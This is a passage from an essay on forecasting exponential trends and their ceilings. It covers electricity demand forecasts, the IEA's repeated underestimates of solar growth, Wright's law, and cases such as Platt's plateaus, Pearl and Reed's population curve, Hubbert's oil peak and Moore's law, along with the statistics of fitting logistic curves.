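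Planners elsewhere also feared shortages. EPRI Journal (1978) reported a federal warning that shortages were possible as early as 1979 and almost certain by the mid-1980s. A utility that runs short of power immediately faces blackouts and public anger, while one that builds too much can spread the cost over decades of customers' bills. This gave planners a reason to prefer high forecasts.

### The surprise of the 2020s

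Forecasters eventually lowered their forecasts too far. *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball*, published in Public Utilities Fortnightly, compared NERC's forecasts from 1983 onwards with the outcomes then available and found that every one had underestimated the growth of peak demand. After about 2007, electricity use in the United States hardly grew, and forecasts were too high again. A Rocky Mountain Institute analysis, reported by Utility Dive, found that utilities overestimated demand by about 1% for each year they looked ahead.

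Forecasters then adjusted to flat demand. The EIA cut its forecast of annual growth for 2015–2030 from 1.3% to 0.3%, according to Electricity Forum's *U.S. Electricity Sales Projections Continue to Fall*. NERC's ten-year forecasts of growth in peak demand dropped below 1% a year, and Utility Dive reported that NERC expected the decline to continue.

Demand growth returned in the mid-2020s, and NERC raised its forecasts quickly. In 2023 it expected summer peak demand in North America to rise by about 79 GW over ten years. A year later it expected a rise of 132 GW, and in its next assessment, published in early 2026, 224 GW. Utility Dive's *Reliability* attributes this last increase, equal to 24%, to new data centres.

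Data centres have also begun to affect actual electricity consumption. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports that the EIA expects total US electricity use to grow by 2.2% in 2026 and commercial use, which includes data centres, to grow by 3.7%. Some local forecasts are much higher. Utility Dive's *Utilities seek PJM, MISO market changes* (2026) reports that the Arizona utility APS expects its sales to double by 2041, which implies growth of nearly 5% a year.

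### Whether the newest forecasts repeat the 1970s

NERC's national forecast of a 24% increase in ten years is equivalent to about 2.2% a year. Forecasters in 1972 expected almost four times that rate. The EIA also estimates that total use will grow by 2.2% in 2026, but it expects growth to slow to 1.6% in 2027, so NERC's forecast requires the recent pace to last for a decade.

Planners in the 1970s extended a trend in electricity use by millions of customers, while planners today add up projects proposed by a fairly small number of companies. A developer can ask several utilities to connect the same data centre and then build it in only one place, or not at all. If the technology companies cut their investment, many projects could be cancelled at once.

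Demand may also fall short of forecasts because there is not enough power to meet it. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Ascend Analytics that more than 80% of the large new users seeking a connection in Texas will have no matching generation by 2030. A forecast that missed for this reason would still be too high, but it would not leave utilities with unwanted plants.

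Warnings of shortages have also returned. A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator found that PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, could in the worst case have power shortfalls on more than 13 days a year by 2030 (described in DiGangi (2026), *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). The warnings of the 1970s sounded as serious, but reserves were growing then. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that PJM's latest auction for future capacity fell 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement. The shortfall is better evidence of a shortage than a trend line is, but it still depends on forecasts, because PJM calculates the requirement from the demand it expects.

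If the forecasts prove too high, someone will again have to pay for unused plants and power lines. More states are approving special tariffs for very large users, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. These tariffs can require a data centre to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less, which would shift some of the bill from households to technology companies.

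## Solar power, where forecasters expected too little

In its 2010 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world would have about 85 GW of solar panels by the end of 2017. The world had about 400 GW by then, according to DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018). The same *Outlook* overestimated nuclear capacity by a third. The IEA continued to underestimate solar power in later editions, and so did most other forecasters.

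### Hoekstra's chart

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, drew the chart that made these errors famous. A black line shows how much solar capacity the world added each year, and a coloured line for each edition of the Outlook shows what the IEA projected. The black line climbs steeply, while the coloured lines leave it almost horizontally, because every year the IEA updated its starting point and then assumed that additions would stay near that level. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) quotes Hoekstra as writing that since 2002 the Outlook had always "assumed the sector would hardly grow or even contract".

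The table compares five editions with what happened later, ten years later where possible.

| Edition | Projected additions (GW a year) | Year compared | Actual additions (GW) | Times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 14 | 2020 | 135 | 10 |
| 2012 | 22 | 2022 | 244 | 11 |
| 2015 | 34 | 2025 | 664 | 19 |
| 2016 | 47 | 2026 | 612 (forecast) | 13 |
| 2018 | About 100 | 2025 | 664 | 7 |

The IEA mostly published total capacity at intervals of several years, so the projected additions are averages. The 2010 figure assumes steady growth from 85 GW in 2017 to the 180 GW projected for 2024. The 2012 figure comes from the total of just over 600 GW for 2035 in pv magazine's *IEA*. Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion* gives the averages for 2015 and 2016. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the flat line of about 100 GW. The actual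 figures from 2022 onwards come from the industry association SolarPower Europe.

The IEA didn't expect most of the growth to come early, which could have made averages misleading. The Energy Watch Group, which campaigns for renewable energy, calculated that the 2015 edition kept yearly additions below their 2013 level until at least 2035. A difference in units does exaggerate the errors. SolarPower Europe counts the direct current that panels can produce, while the IEA's projections count the smaller amount that reaches the grid as alternating current. Measured the IEA's way, the world added a little over 500 GW in 2025, and the 2015 edition was too low by a factor of about 15 instead of 19.

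The projected dates were also far off. In January 2015, the world reached the 180 GW projected for 2024, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. In 2025 alone, it installed more solar capacity than the total the 2012 edition projected for 2035.

Three researchers at LUT University in Finland, who reviewed every Outlook from 1993 to 2022, wrote in pv magazine that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate.

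### The IEA's defence

The IEA replies that its critics misunderstand the Outlook. A spokesperson told DW that it deals with "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on actual government policies. In the New Policies Scenario, which the table uses, governments roughly keep their existing policies and carry out some of those they have announced. Other scenarios assume much stronger action on climate change. On this view, the IEA's figure of 34 GW a year was a calculation of what would happen if governments did little more than they had promised, rather than a prediction.

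Governments did do more. According to the IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, China's solar target for 2020 rose from 1.8 GW in 2008 to 105 GW at the end of 2016. A scenario based on the earlier policies could not have included that increase.

But policy doesn't explain the whole error, because the scenarios with strong climate policies were also much too low, though closer. In the strong-policy case of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2012*, solar panels generate 1,371 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2035. They generated 2,778 TWh in 2025, according to GreentechLead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*. Even in the 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, yearly additions peak at 657 GW in 2040, slightly less than the world installed in 2025. In pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020),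 Hoekstra said that the IEA's defence implies large unplanned subsidies every year, which governments did not always provide.

The IEA also publishes short-term outlooks that it does call forecasts, and these were too low as well. In May 2021 it raised its six-month-old forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% (Carbon Brief, *‘Exceptional new normal’*). It then expected solar additions to pass 160 GW in 2022, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*. The actual figure was about 244 GW.

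Many readers treated the scenarios as forecasts too. Power Magazine, for example, reported the 2010 Outlook's figures as IEA forecasts. The IEA encouraged this reading. It advertised the Outlook as the world's "most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections" and called the New Policies Scenario "our central scenario". Birol's 2019 letter, *Committed to a secure and sustainable energy future for all*, described the IEA's work as analysis of where the energy system was "headed". The error counts somewhat less because the IEA labelled its projections scenarios, but by calling one of them central, it told readers which one to plan around.

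Some critics suspect political motives. Sven Teske, a researcher in Sydney, told DW he had heard unofficially that the amount of nuclear power in the scenarios was "basically dictated". This is hearsay, and it would not explain why forecasters with other employers made the same mistake. BloombergNEF, a research firm that sells forecasts to investors, predicted in 2019 that the world would install 124 to 157 GW in 2021. Two years later it raised that forecast to 160 to 209 GW and admitted that its forecasts had almost always been close to the outcome or well below it, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. EIA's *International Energy Outlook 2016* projected that the United States would have a total of 32 GW of solar capacity by 2025. The country installed about 43 GW in 2025 alone.

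A few forecasts were much closer. Greenpeace's most ambitious scenario projected 2,000 GW of solar capacity worldwide in 2025, about 30% too low, and a 2017 scenario from LUT University projected about 3,500 GW, roughly 20% too high. Both described a world that would run entirely on renewable energy, so Greenpeace and LUT had reasons largely unrelated to forecasting for choosing high figures.

### Costs that were too high

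The IEA also used outdated cost assumptions. For 2012, it put the average cost of solar electricity in the United States and Europe at 23 to 24 US cents per kilowatt-hour, two to three times the market price at the time, according to PES.

In the IEA's model, Energi og Klima explains, solar power becomes cheaper as the world builds more of it. But the model started with costs that were too high, so solar power appeared uncompetitive and the model added only what governments subsidised. These small additions barely lowered the modelled costs, so the model again added very little. Outsiders could not easily check later editions, because the IEA stopped publishing its detailed cost assumptions after 2014.

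Other energy models had the same problem. Wagenvoort's thesis cites a 2022 paper in *Joule* in which Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford compared 2,905 model projections of solar costs with actual costs from 2010 to 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection was as high as 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a fall of 80% rather than the projected 23%, so the average model's costs were almost four times too high by the end of the decade. These models came from many research groups, so a peculiarity of the IEA's model is unlikely to explain the whole error.

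### Wright's law

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time a factory doubled the total number it had built. The general form of Wright's law is

c = c₁ × x^(−b)

where c is the cost of one unit, x is the number produced so far, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how quickly costs fall. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall for each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). Koomey gives a learning rate of 20–25% for solar panels, which means that b is between 0.32 and 0.42.

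World solar capacity grew from 67 GW in 2011 to about 2,900 GW at the end of 2025, which is 5.4 doublings. At those learning rates, Wright's law predicts that costs would fall by 70–79%.

Solar panels suit this process because they are small, identical and made in factories. The world installed more than a billion panels in 2025, assuming about 500 watts each. A manufacturer can try a change on one production line and copy it to the others within months. A nuclear company, by contrast, may build only a few reactors in a decade, at different sites and under changing rules.

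Cheaper panels attract more buyers, which increases production and lowers costs again. Koomey uses this cycle to show that the flat projections were inconsistent. If the world had installed 100 GW a year for two decades from 2018, total capacity would have grown from about 500 to 2,500 GW. Wright's law implies that panels would then have cost 40–49% less, yet the IEA projected no increase in annual installations.

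However, this feedback does not guarantee exponential growth. Suppose that each 1% fall in price raises yearly sales by ε%. Yearly sales are then proportional to x^(bε), and growth is exponential only if bε equals 1. With the learning rates above, ε would have to be between about 2.4 and 3.1, which is a very strong response to price. If buyers respond less, percentage growth slows unless something else adds to demand. Subsidies added to demand for many years, so the IEA was right that policy mattered, but it wrongly assumed that sales would stop growing as soon as policy stopped becoming more generous.

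Wright's law also doesn't prove that production causes the whole fall in cost, since research and other factors may lower costs too, and lower costs may increase production by attracting buyers. When production grows exponentially, Wright's law and a steady yearly fall in cost make almost the same predictions, so solar data alone cannot easily separate them.

### Whether extending the trend would have worked better

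According to the 2012 Outlook, solar panels generated 32 TWh in 2010, after average growth of 42% a year since 2000. The table extends that growth rate and compares the result with the IEA's scenarios. The scenario figures for 2025 assume steady yearly increases between the published figures for 2020 and 2035.

| | 2020 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 42% a year | 1,070 | 6,160 |
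| IEA central scenario | 332 | About 500 |
| IEA strong-policy scenario | 376 | About 710 |
| Actual | About 850 | 2,778 |

After ten years, the extended trend overestimated solar electricity by about 25%, while the central scenario was too low by a factor of 2.6. After fifteen years, in 2025, the trend was too high by a factor of 2.2 and the central scenario was too low by a factor of more than five. The extended trend was closer both times, but its error was growing quickly.

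*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses Hoekstra's chart as an example of people predicting the end of a trend too early, but wrongly describes solar deployment as growing at the same rate every year. The growth rate varied widely from year to year and was lower on average after 2010 than before.

In the five years to 2017, yearly solar additions grew by 27% a year, reaching 97 GW. In early 2019 the IEA itself calculated that at that rate they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. It considered such growth implausible because it "would go beyond any level of construction seen in the past", and calculated that the five largest markets needed only about 70 GW a year to meet their stated ambitions. The next table shows the years between 2020 and 2030.

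| Year | Growth of 27% a year (GW) | Actual additions (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 199 | 135 |
| 2022 | 320 | 244 |
| 2023 | 407 | 452 |
| 2024 | 517 | 595 |
| 2025 | 656 | 664 |
| 2026 | 834 | 612 (forecast) |

The trend's forecast for 2025 was only 1% too low, partly by luck. The trend was almost 50% too high in 2020 and will probably be about a third too high in 2026. Still, it was never nearly as far off as a flat forecast of 100 GW was by 2025.

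The IEA had a reasonable argument for caution. It noted that onshore wind kept getting cheaper while yearly additions fell from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017. It also expected each extra solar panel to become less valuable as solar's share grew, because all panels produce most of their electricity at the same time of day. Both points were correct, but neither showed that yearly solar additions would level off at 100 GW. Wind additions later reached new records.

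A forecaster can also allow for a ceiling without assuming that growth is about to stop. Wagenvoort fitted an asymmetric S-curve to solar data up to 2010 and forecast the next fifteen years. The median forecast was slightly too low, and actual output stayed just inside the 95% range. But Wagenvoort designed the method long after 2010, and when given nuclear data up to 1974, it overestimated nuclear output in 2024 by a factor of more than four.

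### The slowdown in 2025 and 2026

Yearly additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026) forecasts a temporary decline in 2026, with a central estimate of 612 GW, a drop of 8%. SolarPower Europe's low estimate is a drop of 25%, according to PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity*. BloombergNEF forecast in December 2025 that additions would fall only from 655 to 649 GW, well within its margin of error. By June 2026, Chinese installations had slowed so much that a global decline looked likely, according to pv magazine's *Global solar demand on track for first annual decline in two decades* (2026).

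Most of the expected decline comes from China, which installed 382 GW in 2025, 57% of the world total. SolarPower Europe expects installations there to drop 24% after policy changes (pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW*). Installations in the rest of the world would then grow 14%, from 282 GW to about 322 GW. A change in Chinese policy could reverse much of the decline, but BloombergNEF also blames saturation in major markets and describes the industry as "entering a low-growth phase" (Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says*, 2025). BloombergNEF expects additions to recover to 688 GW in 2027 (TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installations Set For 1st Annual Decline In 2026*).

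Recent solar panel prices are a poor guide to future costs. IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) reports that prices in China have fallen more than 60% since 2023, while manufacturers have lost almost $5 billion. Some of that fall came from companies selling at a loss, which they cannot do indefinitely.

If additions did peak in 2025 and total capacity follows a symmetric logistic curve, 2025 would be the curve's midpoint, and capacity would level off at about twice that year's level, or 5,800 GW. A single decline is weak evidence of a peak, since wind additions also fell for two years and then recovered. The IEA's 2025 Outlook again projects nearly flat additions, about 540 GW a year to 2035 under current policies, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The IEA's past underestimates are a reason to doubt this projection,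 but Clauser doubted aircraft engineers for the same kind of reason just as aircraft stopped getting faster.

Estimates of the eventual ceiling vary widely. Wagenvoort's median forecast for 2050 is about 75,000 GW, roughly 26 times the capacity at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 13,000 to 430,000 GW. The forecast uses data only through 2024, before the slowdown.

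## Ceilings that were called too early

Unlike Stine and Gelsinger, some forecasters said that exponential trends were about to level off. They were right that nothing can double forever, but many put the ceiling much too low.

### Platt's plateaus

In *The Step to Man* (1965), John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, applied this argument to almost everything. He compared technical progress to a colony of bacteria, which doubles with each generation until its food runs short. He thought that many trends were already passing the middle of their S-curves, and that the slowdown might become one of the major social changes of the next 30 years. The table shows how his main claims turned out.

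| Trend | Platt's claim in 1965 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel speed | Acceleration is "finished" | The jet record rose 6%, and airliners fly no faster | Right |
| Size of bombs | Armies have no need for larger ones | A Soviet test of about 50 megatons in 1961 is still the largest | Right |
| US research spending | Will stay close to 3% of the economy | Between about 2.1% and 3.5% | Right |
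| World population | Growth must slow within two long lifetimes | The growth rate began to fall around 1970 | Right |
| Accelerator energy | Many doubt another factor of 100,000 by 2000 | A factor of 18 or 35,000, depending on the measure | Mixed |
| Computing speed | Designers see a factor of 10 or 100 ahead, not 100,000 by 1985 | A factor of about 600 by 1985 and 100,000 by 1996 | Mixed |
| Communication | Little remains except to extend the networks | Capacity grew by a factor of millions | Wrong |
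| Infectious disease | Medicine has "essentially wiped out" malaria, syphilis, tuberculosis and polio | Tuberculosis still kills over a million people a year and malaria about 600,000 | Wrong |

Platt based his claim about speed on a physical limit, orbital speed, and his claim about bombs on what armies wanted. Governments could have built bigger bombs but had little reason to, because the area a bomb destroys grows only as the two-thirds power of its energy. Ten one-megaton bombs destroy about twice as much land as one ten-megaton bomb.

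Platt calculated that world population, doubling every 40 years, would grow from 3 billion to 25 billion by 2080. He used this figure to show that such growth could not last, and expected starvation or deliberate birth control to end it. The United Nations now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

Particle accelerators speed up subatomic particles so that physicists can study their collisions. Accelerator energies had risen from 500,000 electronvolts in the late 1920s to 50 billion (50 GeV) for a machine under construction in 1965, or tenfold every seven years. Platt expected the growth to end because of cost. He thought a 1,000 GeV machine might need international funding and ten years of work by thousands of physicists and engineers.

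In the 1990s the most powerful accelerator, the Tevatron near Chicago, gave each particle 900 GeV, only 18 times Platt's 50 GeV. But the Tevatron made two beams collide head-on, while older machines mostly fired one beam at a stationary target. A particle that hits a stationary target carries most of its energy onward, so little is left to create new particles. To match two colliding beams of energy E, a single beam would need approximately

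2E²/m

where m is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, 0.938 GeV. For the Tevatron this comes to about 1.7 million GeV, or 35,000 times Platt's figure. By the same measure, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva passed the factor of 100,000 in 2010, only ten years later than the old trend implied.

Platt was therefore right about the energy of each beam but wrong about the energy physicists could use. He was also right that money would become a serious obstacle. In 1993 Congress cancelled a much larger American accelerator after spending about $2 billion on it.

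**Computers.** Platt estimated that computers had improved by a factor of about 100,000 in twenty years. The leading supercomputer of 1964 could do about 3 million calculations a second, and the Cray-2 of 1985 could do 1.9 billion, about 630 times as many. The designers' highest figure was therefore too low by a factor of six, but they were right not to expect another factor of 100,000 by 1985. A gain of that size took about 32 years. By 2024 the fastest machine was more than 500 billion times as fast as the one from 1964.

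Platt also warned that computers were approaching a natural limit, because no signal can travel faster than light. Light crosses a machine one metre wide in 3.3 nanoseconds, or about 300 million times a second. The leading supercomputer of 1964 had a clock rate of 10 MHz, so this limit was only about 30 times higher. The speed of light does limit computers, but the limit rises as the machine shrinks. Light crosses a chip one centimetre wide in a hundredth of the time. Engineers shrank the machines and later made many processors work at the same time.

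Platt made a different mistake, about what people would do with the technology. He found it hard to see how even much more powerful computers could change daily life as much as existing ones already had. He also thought communication was nearly complete once people could send sound and pictures around the world within two seconds. The delay has mattered little since then, but capacity has grown. An Atlantic cable laid in 1965 could carry about 140 telephone calls, while one that opened in 2021 has room for nearly four billion. People used the extra capacity for things Platt did not consider.

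### A ceiling for the US population

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910. Their curve had a ceiling of about 197 million people and an inflection point in 1914. The table compares the curve with later censuses.

| Year | Pearl and Reed's curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 124 | 123 |
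| 1950 | 150 | 151 |
| 1970 | 169 | 203 |
| 2020 | 191 | 331 |

The curve was within about 1% of the census forty years after the last data point, but the US population passed the curve's ceiling in the 1960s. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* attributes the later growth to the United States being open to immigration, unlike the world as a whole. The baby boom after the Second World War also raised the population well above the curve.

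Pearl and Reed allowed for such surprises by suggesting that a population could begin a new logistic curve, with a higher ceiling, before it reached the ceiling of the old one. This is a sensible description of history, and it resembles the stacked S-curves of technology. But it makes a ceiling much less useful as a forecast, because any growth beyond it can be explained as the start of a new curve.

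In 1960, by contrast, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a curve for world population that had no ceiling. Like Stine's curve for speed, it reached infinity on a particular date, Friday, 13 November 2026. The forecast for any year was roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The biologist Joel Cohen, quoted by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, says that the exact day was a joke about von Foerster's birthday and that the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, adds that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene. The curve did well for three decades, and world population was ahead of it in 1994, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* But people were having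 fewer children, and by 2020 the curve gave more than 26 billion people when the world had fewer than 8 billion.

### Hubbert's oil peak

M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at the oil company Shell, had a better reason than Pearl and Reed to expect a ceiling, because the ground contains a finite amount of oil. If the total extracted so far follows a logistic curve, yearly production follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks when half of the recoverable oil is gone. In 1956 Hubbert took the recoverable total from geological estimates instead of fitting it to the production data. He calculated that US production would peak around 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it was 200 billion.

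U.S. oil production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen by almost half. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale, a dense rock, by drilling sideways through it and cracking it with high-pressure fluid. Production passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024. The United States has now produced more oil than Hubbert's higher estimate of what it would ever produce.

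Hubbert's forecast was still very useful, because anyone who relied on it had the direction of US production right for almost four decades after the peak. His global forecast was less accurate. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues note in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) that he expected a world peak between 1985 and 2000, and that later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while world production continued to rise. They were all right that oil is finite, but the recoverable amount depends on prices and drilling methods as well as geology.

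### The end of Moore's law

Engineers have predicted the end of Moore's law since the 1970s, often on physical grounds. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology calculated that the shortest workable transistor would be about a quarter of a micrometre long. Chipmakers reached that length in the late 1990s and went on to make shorter transistors. Many engineers also expected trouble at about one micrometre, because manufacturers print circuits with light and cannot easily print details much smaller than its wavelength. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths and also found ways to print finer details without changing the wavelength.

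In 2013 Robert Colwell, formerly Intel's chief chip architect, said 2020 was the earliest anyone could call Moore's law dead. Such predictions were so common that Peter Lee of Microsoft Research joked that the number of people predicting the law's death doubled every two years.

Whether Colwell was right depends on what counts as a chip. Nvidia's A100 processor of 2020 had 54 billion transistors and its B200 of 2024 had 208 billion, so the count doubled about every two years. But the B200 consists of two pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each, and the number per piece took about four years to double.

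The long-run growth in transistor counts is remarkable. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and doubling that every two years gives about 170 billion by early 2024. Forecasters who named a physical obstacle were often right that the existing method would fail there, but they were wrong to assume the whole trend would stop too.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

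Pearl and Reed's curve shows how a model can fit the past very well and still give the wrong ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues explain why this happens so often. They replace the bracket in the logistic equation, 1 − y/L, with a more general function, H(y):

y' = k × H(y) × y

H(y) is the share of the initial growth rate, k, that remains when the quantity has reached y. It starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling, L. Early data give a good estimate of k but almost no information about when H will fall, because H is still close to 1.

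The problem can be even worse than this. Sandberg and colleagues give the example

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

H therefore stays at exactly 1 until the quantity reaches half of its ceiling, then falls in a straight line to 0. Until the halfway point, growth is perfectly exponential. Suppose two quantities start at 100 and double every two years, but one has a ceiling of 10,000 and the other a ceiling of a million. They are identical for more than eleven years, until both reach 5,000. At year 20 the first is at almost 10,000 and the second is above 102,000. A forecaster with perfect measurements from the first eleven years could not have known which ceiling applied.

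Logistic curves have this difficulty too, even though three exact measurements are enough to calculate the whole curve, including its ceiling. A forecaster who chooses a logistic curve has already assumed how growth will slow down, so the calculated ceiling depends on that assumption as well as on the data.

Technologies can easily violate the assumption. If enthusiasts buy a product first and behave differently from everyone else, early sales reveal little about the rest of the market. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated epidemics, each spreading through a small group and a large one. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differ between the two epidemics, but the case numbers match for 18 days and then diverge sharply.

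Noise also makes the ceiling hard to estimate, even when the curve really is logistic. In 500 trials, the researchers estimated a curve's ceiling from five noisy measurements taken before its inflection point. The true ceiling was 1, and the average estimate was 0.88 when they did not know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did. This was an easy test, because they considered only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the correct answer. They warn that any single estimate is much less certain than the average.

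Forecasters who fit these curves also tend to predict that the slowdown is about to begin. In another simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues fitted a new logistic curve each time more data arrived. Until the real inflection point arrived, each fit placed it close to the date of the forecast. This happens because fitted ceilings tend to be about twice the current level, and a logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling.

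Pearl and Reed's result matches this pattern closely. Their ceiling was 2.1 times the 92 million people counted in the last census they used, and their inflection point came only four years after that census. Forecasters repeated the error during the COVID-19 pandemic. A paper published in July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the actual number was at least ten times as high.

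### Evidence from 120 growth histories

Wagenvoort measured this bias in 10,000 simulations and found that the usual methods underestimate the ceiling until the data cover roughly the first 30–40% of the curve. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, even a method designed for that kind of noise gave a typical estimate of only about 40% of the correct value. A more common method gave a typical estimate of about 70%, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times its value.

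The thesis proposes a correction based on the growth rate and the amount of noise, which the forecaster can estimate from early data with little bias. The forecaster simulates many growth curves with the same growth rate and noise but a known ceiling, fits each one in the usual way, and calculates how far the estimated ceilings fall short at the same stage of growth as the real data. If they average 40% of the true ceiling, the forecaster divides the original estimate by 0.4.

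In the simulations, this correction removed nearly all of the typical error at 5% of the ceiling. But it works only if the growth curve and the noise have the assumed forms. With twice as much noise, the corrected estimates at the earliest stages were still too low. Wagenvoort also applied the method to only 15 years of noisy data to forecast that electric vehicles could reach about 70% of new car sales in 2030, but describes such applications as illustrations.

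The 120 growth histories provide evidence of a different kind, because they show how growth slowed in technologies that have already matured. They range from canals to mobile phones. For these technologies, the share of the initial growth rate that remains is approximately

H(y) = 1 − (y/L)^(2/3)

At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has already fallen 22% from its initial value, compared with 10% on a logistic curve. The inflection point comes at about 46% of the ceiling instead of 50%. Growth therefore usually slows early and gradually, unlike in Sandberg and colleagues' example, where it does not slow until halfway to the ceiling.

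Because of this regularity, the thesis's method could typically predict later levels to within a factor of two, sometimes decades ahead, starting from 5% of the eventual ceiling. But a forecaster at the time would not have known that a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling, which the researchers could measure only in hindsight. They also selected the 120 histories from 1,362 data series and included only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. Wagenvoort acknowledges that this may favour successful technologies.

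The method's own forecasts are also very uncertain. Its estimates of how close solar power is to its ceiling range from 0.3% to 14%, so the highest estimate of the ceiling is almost fifty times the lowest.

### What justifies a ceiling

To set a ceiling, a forecaster needs a physical or economic reason that is independent of the growth curve. Some limits are easy to establish. An epidemic cannot infect more people than exist, and a product's market share cannot exceed 100%. When the only evidence is a curve fitted to early data, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating the estimated ceiling as a lower bound. If there is reason to think growth starts to slow sharply while the quantity is still small, they suggest treating it as an upper bound.

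An independent estimate can be useful even if it is rough. On a logistic curve, the time left until the inflection point is

doubling time × log₂(L/y − 1)

where the doubling time is the one at the start of the curve. If a quantity that doubles every two years has reached 1% of its ceiling, the inflection point is about 13 years away. If the real ceiling is ten times as high, it is about 20 years away. A tenfold error in the ceiling thus moves the date by less than seven years. For a quantity that doubles every ten years, the same error moves it by 33 years. Hubbert's forecast benefited from this effect, since a third more oil delayed his peak by only about five years.

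The forecaster also has to check whether the limit applies to the quantity itself or only to the current way of increasing it. The speed at which an aircraft enters orbit is fixed by the Earth's gravity, but the minimum transistor length that Hoeneisen and Mead calculated depended partly on materials and voltages that engineers could change.

Economic limits need the same check. Platt's doubts about accelerators relied on the cost of building ever larger machines of the existing kind, but colliding beams gave physicists far more useful energy for their money. His limit on research spending depended on how much of its income a country was willing to spend on research, which a better machine does not change. US research spending stayed below 3% of the economy for most of the next half century.

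## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. For jet speed and the fusion triple product, the forecast shown is the past trend extended, because no ratio can be calculated from Stine's forecast of near-infinite speed, and the fusion planners forecast power plants rather than the triple product.

| Quantity | Length of trend (years) | Forecast | Outcome | Error | What ended or sustained growth | Limit known beforehand? |
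|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet speed record | 52 | Over 90,000 km/h by late 2026 | 3,530 km/h | 25 times too high | Ended by heat, fuel use and weak demand | Largely |
| Fusion triple product | 26 | 6,000 by 2000 | 790 | 8 times too high | Ended by the cost of the next machine | Yes |
| Processor clock rate | About 30 | 28.8 GHz in 2016 (2001 roadmap) | 5.5 GHz | 5 times too high | Ended by heat and leakage | Yes |
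| US electricity demand | 12 | Doubles in ten years | Rose 29% | 1.5 times too high | Ended by higher prices and a slower economy | No |
| World nuclear capacity | 10 | 3,600 GW in 2000 (IAEA, 1975) | 350 GW | 10 times too high | Ended by cost, regulation and weak demand | Partly |
| Solar capacity added per year | 10 | 14 GW in 2020 (IEA, 2010) | 135 GW | 10 times too low | Sustained by subsidies and falling costs | None identified |
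| Computing speed | 20 | 10 to 100 times faster by 1985 (Platt, 1965) | 630 times faster | At least 6 times too low | Sustained by smaller parts | Yes, but far off |
| US population | 120 | 191 million in 2020 (Pearl and Reed, 1920) | 331 million | 1.7 times too low | Sustained by immigration and a baby boom | No |

The nuclear and solar forecasts both missed by a factor of ten, but the nuclear forecast looked 25 years ahead and the solar forecast only ten. How long a trend had already lasted was a poor guide to whether it would continue, since jet speed stopped rising after 52 years of growth and solar power kept growing beyond its first ten years.

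In every case except electricity demand, engineers or planners knew about the main obstacle, or at least had it on a list, years before the trend ended, so ignorance of the obstacles doesn't explain most of the overshoots. But Platt also knew of a real limit, the speed of light, and computers were nowhere near it. A forecaster therefore needs some way to tell which obstacles will matter soon.

### Energy and speed against information

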